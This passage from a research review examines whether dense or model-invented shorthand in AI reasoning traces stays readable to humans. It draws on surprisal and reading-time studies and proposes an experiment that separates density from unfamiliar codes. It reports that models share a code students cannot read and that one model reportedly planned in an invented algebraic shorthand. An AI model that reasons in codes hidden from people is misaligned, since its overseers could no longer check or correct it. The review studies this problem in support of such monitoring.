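These models therefore seem to share a code that the students didn't know. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because different models learn from overlapping material, including many languages and systems of symbols. A person who knew more of those languages, or had time to practice, might do better than the students. But a second model's success can't replace a test with people, because it may depend on knowledge that the models share and people lack.

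BabelTele is also very unpredictable to language models. Zhu and colleagues measured its perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal, under eight models. For Llama-3-8B, perplexity was 9.6 on the original passages, 11.3 on ordinary summaries and 176.6 on BabelTele. The average surprisal was therefore about 3.3 bits per token on the originals and 7.5 on BabelTele. High surprisal would flag this text as unusual, but other models can still answer questions from it.

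Accuracy scores also don't show how much reasoning a reader needed. In the same test, DeepSeek wrote an average of 473 reasoning tokens when answering from the original passages, 773 when reading GPT-5.4's BabelTele, and 2,493 when reading Kimi's. Larger readers weren't always better. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters did slightly worse on Gemini's BabelTele than one with 27 billion, even though it did better on the originals.

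Zhu and colleagues prompted their models to write this way, and the models were condensing documents rather than solving problems. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training for correct answers produces similar text. However, *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites a report from the ARC Prize Foundation that GPT-6 Astra invented an algebraic shorthand and planned in it while solving games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

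A model reader can also fail where a person would succeed. Phi-3-Mini may struggle with a 581-token solution from GPT-OSS-120B because it can't supply a missing line of algebra that a math teacher would easily fill in. The transfer utility, drift and tandem studies didn't test how well people could use the traces, so it is unknown how often this happens. Researchers could find out by giving people and small models the same partial traces and comparing which ones each group can finish.

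## How does information density affect human readers?

People take longer to read words they don't expect. Psychologists have measured this effect in ordinary prose, such as stories and newspaper articles, and found roughly how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds. The measurements also show a problem with using a language model's surprisal to estimate human effort, because the most capable models predict text much better than people do.

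### Unexpected words take longer to read

*The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic* (Smith and Levy, 2013) starts with an example in which people read "play" faster after "The children went outside to" than after "My brother came inside to". The word makes sense in both, but more than 90% of people who continue the first sentence write "play" next, while almost nobody does for the second.

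According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, the effort of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind the theory in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*. A reader keeps several interpretations of a sentence in mind, each with a probability, and updates these probabilities as each word arrives. The size of the update, measured as a KL divergence, equals the word's surprisal. Suppose four interpretations are equally likely, and the next word is certain under one and impossible under the others. The word had a probability of 1/4, so its surprisal is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The surviving interpretation's probability rises from 1/4 to 1, so the divergence is also 2 bits.

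A simpler theory is that readers guess the next word and lose a fixed amount of time whenever they guess wrong. Reading time would then fall in a straight line as a word's probability rises. The review *Prediction in reading* illustrates how the two theories differ. If effort follows surprisal, raising a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.1 saves as much time as raising it from 0.5 to 1, because both changes double it. Under the guessing theory, the second change saves ten times as much.

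Smith and Levy analyzed the eye movements of 10 people reading over 50,000 words of British newspaper text, and the key presses of 35 students who revealed a passage one word at a time. Reading time rose in proportion to surprisal for words with probabilities from almost 1 down to one in a million. The difference in reading time between words with probabilities of one in a million and one in 100,000 was as large as the difference between words with probabilities of 1% and 10%. Guessing can't explain this, because readers would almost never guess a word with either of the two lowest probabilities.

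Smith and Levy suggest that the logarithm appears because people process a word in small pieces. The probabilities of the pieces multiply, while the times to process them add up, and a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. This works even if the cost of each piece follows a straight line. Suppose that a piece with probability p costs 1 − p, and that a word with probability P has k equally predictable pieces. The word then costs

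k × (1 − P^(1/k))

With one piece, a word with a probability of one in a thousand takes 0.999 units of effort to read, and a word with a probability of one in a million takes 1.000. With 100 pieces, they take 6.7 and 12.9 units, which is close to the doubling that surprisal theory predicts for the less probable word.

The result has held up fairly well. Shain and colleagues analyzed over 2.2 million data points from six English reading datasets, and a logarithmic effect of word predictability fit better overall than a linear one. Brothers and Kuperberg had found a linear effect in 2021 using carefully controlled sentences, but a 2026 eye-tracking replication found a logarithmic one, according to *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

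### A few milliseconds per bit

Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, found that surprisal helped to predict reading times in every language. Each extra bit of surprisal added only about 2 to 4 milliseconds to the time spent reading a word. In most of the languages, the reader's uncertainty before seeing the word, measured as entropy, also helped to predict reading times, which suggests that people slow down when they are unsure what is coming.

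If the price per bit is constant, the time to read a passage is roughly

time ≈ a × (number of words) + b × (total surprisal in bits)

where a is the time for a perfectly predictable word and b is 2 to 4 milliseconds. Word length and other factors matter too. People usually spend up to about 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on, so the first term is much larger than the second. Dropping a word that the reader can easily fill in should therefore save time overall, even if the next word becomes a few bits more surprising.

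This arithmetic doesn't work when the reader doesn't know the code. In the abbreviated algebra step "E1 s5 T15", the last item had a surprisal of 6 bits for a newcomer. At 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit, that would add 12 to 24 milliseconds of reading time, but nobody can work out what an unfamiliar label means that quickly. The rate per bit comes from people reading words they mostly knew, in sentences they could mostly understand.

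The evidence also comes from prose without much notation. Smith and Levy excluded words that contained numerals, stood next to punctuation, or didn't appear in their reference collection of British English, as well as words that came shortly after these. Their analysis would have skipped both "E1 s5 T15" and "3x + 5 = 20 ⇒ 3x = 15" entirely.

### Why include an optional "that"?

Uniform information density is the hypothesis that speakers spread information evenly over what they say, partly by adding or leaving out optional words. In "She knew the answer was wrong", a reader who reaches "answer" may think that she knew the answer. The word "was" then has to signal that a new clause has started. In "She knew that the answer was wrong", the word "that" signals the new clause earlier.

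Suppose the start of a clause carries 3 bits of information, and "was" carries 1 more bit once the reader expects a clause. The table ignores the basic time needed to read an extra word.

| | With "that" | Without "that" |
|---|---|---|
| Bits on "that" | 3 | – |
| Bits on "was" | 1 | 4 |
| Total effort, if proportional to bits | 4 | 4 |
| Total effort, if proportional to bits squared | 9 + 1 = 10 | 16 |

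Spreading information out reduces a reader's total effort only if very surprising words are disproportionately hard to read. If effort is proportional to surprisal, the total stays the same.

There is good evidence that speakers spread information out. Smith and Levy cite several studies in which people lengthened or shortened parts of their speech, keeping the information per unit of time roughly constant. The habit of keeping "that" before unpredictable words fits the same pattern. In 2007, Levy and Jaeger proposed that speakers do this to make comprehension easier for their audience, which would make sense if listeners' effort rises faster than surprisal.

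The reading data give this explanation little support. Smith and Levy added a squared term to their analysis and found no sign of extra difficulty at high surprisal in either eye movements or key presses. Shain and colleagues compared several curves, and effort proportional to surprisal fit better overall than effort proportional to surprisal raised to the power of 4/3 or 2. But the 4/3 curve fit better on one of the six datasets, and many of the curves fit almost equally well. Shain and colleagues therefore don't rule out the hypothesis, which doesn't specify how steep the curve should be, though they think squared surprisal is probably too steep.

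Speakers might have other reasons to even out information. Smith and Levy point out that listeners fall behind if speech keeps coming faster than they can understand it, so it helps to slow down for difficult content. This matters less for a written trace, because readers set their own pace. Clark and colleagues mention evidence that speakers' choices also depend on which words come to mind first. If so, saying an optional "that" could give the speaker time to plan the rest of the sentence, and any benefit to the audience would be a side effect.

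An optional word can help a reader by preventing a misreading. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) discusses sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. People often find these sentences very hard, but surprisal from large language models predicts only mild difficulty. Oh and Linzen suggest that a model can track several possible sentence structures at once, while people tend to commit to one. "She knew the answer was wrong" is a much milder case, but a model's surprisal may similarly understate how much adding "that" after "knew" helps a person.

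### Larger models are worse at predicting reading times

For many years, language models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting how long people would spend reading it, but this stopped being true as models grew. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families on reading times from 181 people reading stories and 10 people reading newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model's surprisal fit the reading times best, and the fit worsened with each larger model.

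The larger models were worst at predicting reading times for nouns and adjectives, especially names. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability, so the second word has very little surprisal. People slow down at names more than the models predict. On the words with the worst predictions, the average surprisal of the smallest and largest models typically differed by more than 2 bits.

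Rescaling the surprisal values doesn't solve the problem. Larger models assign less surprisal overall, so the best-fitting formula has to predict more reading time per bit. It then overestimates reading times for words like conjunctions, which are about equally predictable for large and small models.

How well a language model predicts human reading times seems to depend on the amount of training text as well as the model's size. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models of contemporary size predicted reading times best after about two billion training tokens and got worse after that. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion.

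Models also have much better short-term memory than people. When a passage repeats, a model can assign a probability close to 1 to each word the second time. People predict the repeated words much less accurately, and they don't speed up as much as they would if they remembered the passage exactly. If a trace defines the shorthand E1 once and uses it again 3,000 tokens later, it may be entirely predictable to a language model, while a person has to scroll back to find out what it means.

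It is still unclear how much of the mismatch comes from memory. Oh and Linzen cite several studies in which limiting a model's access to earlier words improved its fit to reading times. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that a fading memory made models trained on human-sized amounts of text better at language and worse at predicting reading times. The pattern of errors also didn't match the theory that models predict reading times poorly because they have memorized rare words.

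Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a different explanation. Using eye movements from 470 people, they found that reading times were most closely related to how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Adding more context weakened the relationship. They argue that the eyes must start moving to the next word before the brain has fully worked out how the current one fits into the sentence, so reading time depends heavily on shallow patterns. Language models learn these patterns early in training and later move beyond them, which would explain why their fit to reading times peaks and then declines.

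The most capable model available is therefore a poor choice for estimating reading time from surprisal. In Shain and colleagues' comparison, the small version of GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters. A capable model is likely to underestimate human effort, particularly for names, technical terms and anything the trace has already mentioned. But surprisal that predicts reading times well doesn't necessarily measure comprehension well. If Michaelov and Levy are right that the time people spend on a word depends mostly on its immediate neighbors, a reader can move smoothly through a familiar-looking sentence without following the argument.

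### When users ask again

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) looked for signs of confusion in about 43,100 conversations on finance and 41,500 on health that people in the US had with ChatGPT or Gemini between July and October 2025. The users agreed to share their chat histories for payment.

The researchers looked for two signs of difficulty. One was a prompt that closely resembled an earlier one in the same conversation. The other was a message saying that the AI's answer was confusing, such as "I don't get your answer". They used a trained classifier to identify these messages.

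One measure of information density is the number of content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) divided by the number of function words. "She knew that the answer was wrong" has four content words (knew, answer, was, wrong) and three function words (she, that, the), so its density is 1.33. Without "that", the density is 2. This ratio doesn't depend on how predictable the words are, so it can differ a lot from bits per word.

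Density by itself had no detectable relationship with either sign of difficulty. The table gives the odds ratio for each additional content word per function word, adjusted for topic, the user's goal, and other features of the text. None of the four ratios differs significantly from 1, which would mean no relationship.

| Topic | Repeated prompts | Requests for clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1.01 | 1.02 |
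| Health | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Wang and colleagues found that density and answer length interacted, but only for requests for clarification about finance. Longer answers went with fewer such requests when density was low and more when it was high, and the two trends crossed at roughly 150 to 200 words. The interaction was not significant for requests for clarification about health, or for repeated prompts on either topic, so the finance result needs replication.

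Users repeated prompts less often when answers were longer. The odds ratio was 0.997 per word for both topics, so the odds of a repeated prompt were about a quarter lower when answers were 100 words longer. This is some evidence that shorter answers aren't always clearer, but it may partly reflect how the researchers measured length. They averaged the length of all answers in a conversation unless the user repeated a prompt, in which case they included only the answers before the repeat. If answers tend to get longer as a conversation goes on, this would make longer answers look more helpful than they are.

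Confusion was more clearly related to the user's goal than to density. Users trying to learn about finance had 2.57 times the odds of asking for clarification, compared with otherwise similar conversations without that goal. For users who wanted a simple fact, the odds were 0.75 times as high. An answer that is clear to someone who only needs an interest rate can still confuse someone trying to understand how interest works.

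These signs miss people who gave up and people who misunderstood without noticing. Some people also repeat a prompt because the answer was clear but wrong. The conversations contained answers written for users, not reasoning traces. The density measure might not work on shorthand, because it is undefined for text with no function words.

### The same density for different readers

Because surprisal depends on the reader, expertise should change how hard a text is to read. In Oh and Linzen's example, the last word of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo" is easy to predict for someone who knows the fact and nearly impossible for someone who doesn't. They also describe a study of experts in subjects such as biology and physics. Training a language model on some textbooks from the relevant field made it better at predicting how these experts read, but training it on too many made it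 worse. An expert's expectations therefore differ from a general reader's, but are less accurate than those of a model that has learned the whole field.

Research on teaching suggests the same. Wang and colleagues cite the expertise reversal effect, in which explanations that help beginners become useless or even harmful for people who already know the material. For example, a sentence explaining how to subtract 5 from both sides might help a child but slow down a mathematician. This makes it plausible that experts benefit from dense notation, but neither finding comes from a direct test of notation.

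The existing studies of people and AI text also leave a gap. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg didn't vary how dense their traces were, and Zhu and colleagues tested students on documents rather than on reasoning. To learn how density affects a person reading a trace, researchers would need to change the density and the code separately. They could take traces that solve the same problems in the same steps and write each one in four ways:

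| Version | Compression ratio | Who should be able to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | Lower | Both groups |
| Standard notation | Higher | People with mathematical training |
| Private abbreviations | The same as standard notation | Neither group |
| Private abbreviations with a key | The same, not counting the key | Both groups, with effort |

Half the participants would have mathematical training. Each person would see only one version of a given problem, and would predict the answer from part of the trace, find an error the researchers inserted, and explain what a particular symbol refers to. The researchers would also record reading times and confidence, since a confident wrong answer is worse for monitoring than an admission of confusion.

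If density itself is the problem, both groups should do worse with standard notation than with full sentences. If the problem is an unfamiliar code, trained readers should do well with the notation and badly with the private abbreviations, even though the compression ratios match. A key to the abbreviations should then restore much of their accuracy but slow them down somewhat.

The experiment could be fairly small. Researchers would need about 80 independent answers for each version in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 60%. They would need more if each person answered several questions, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.
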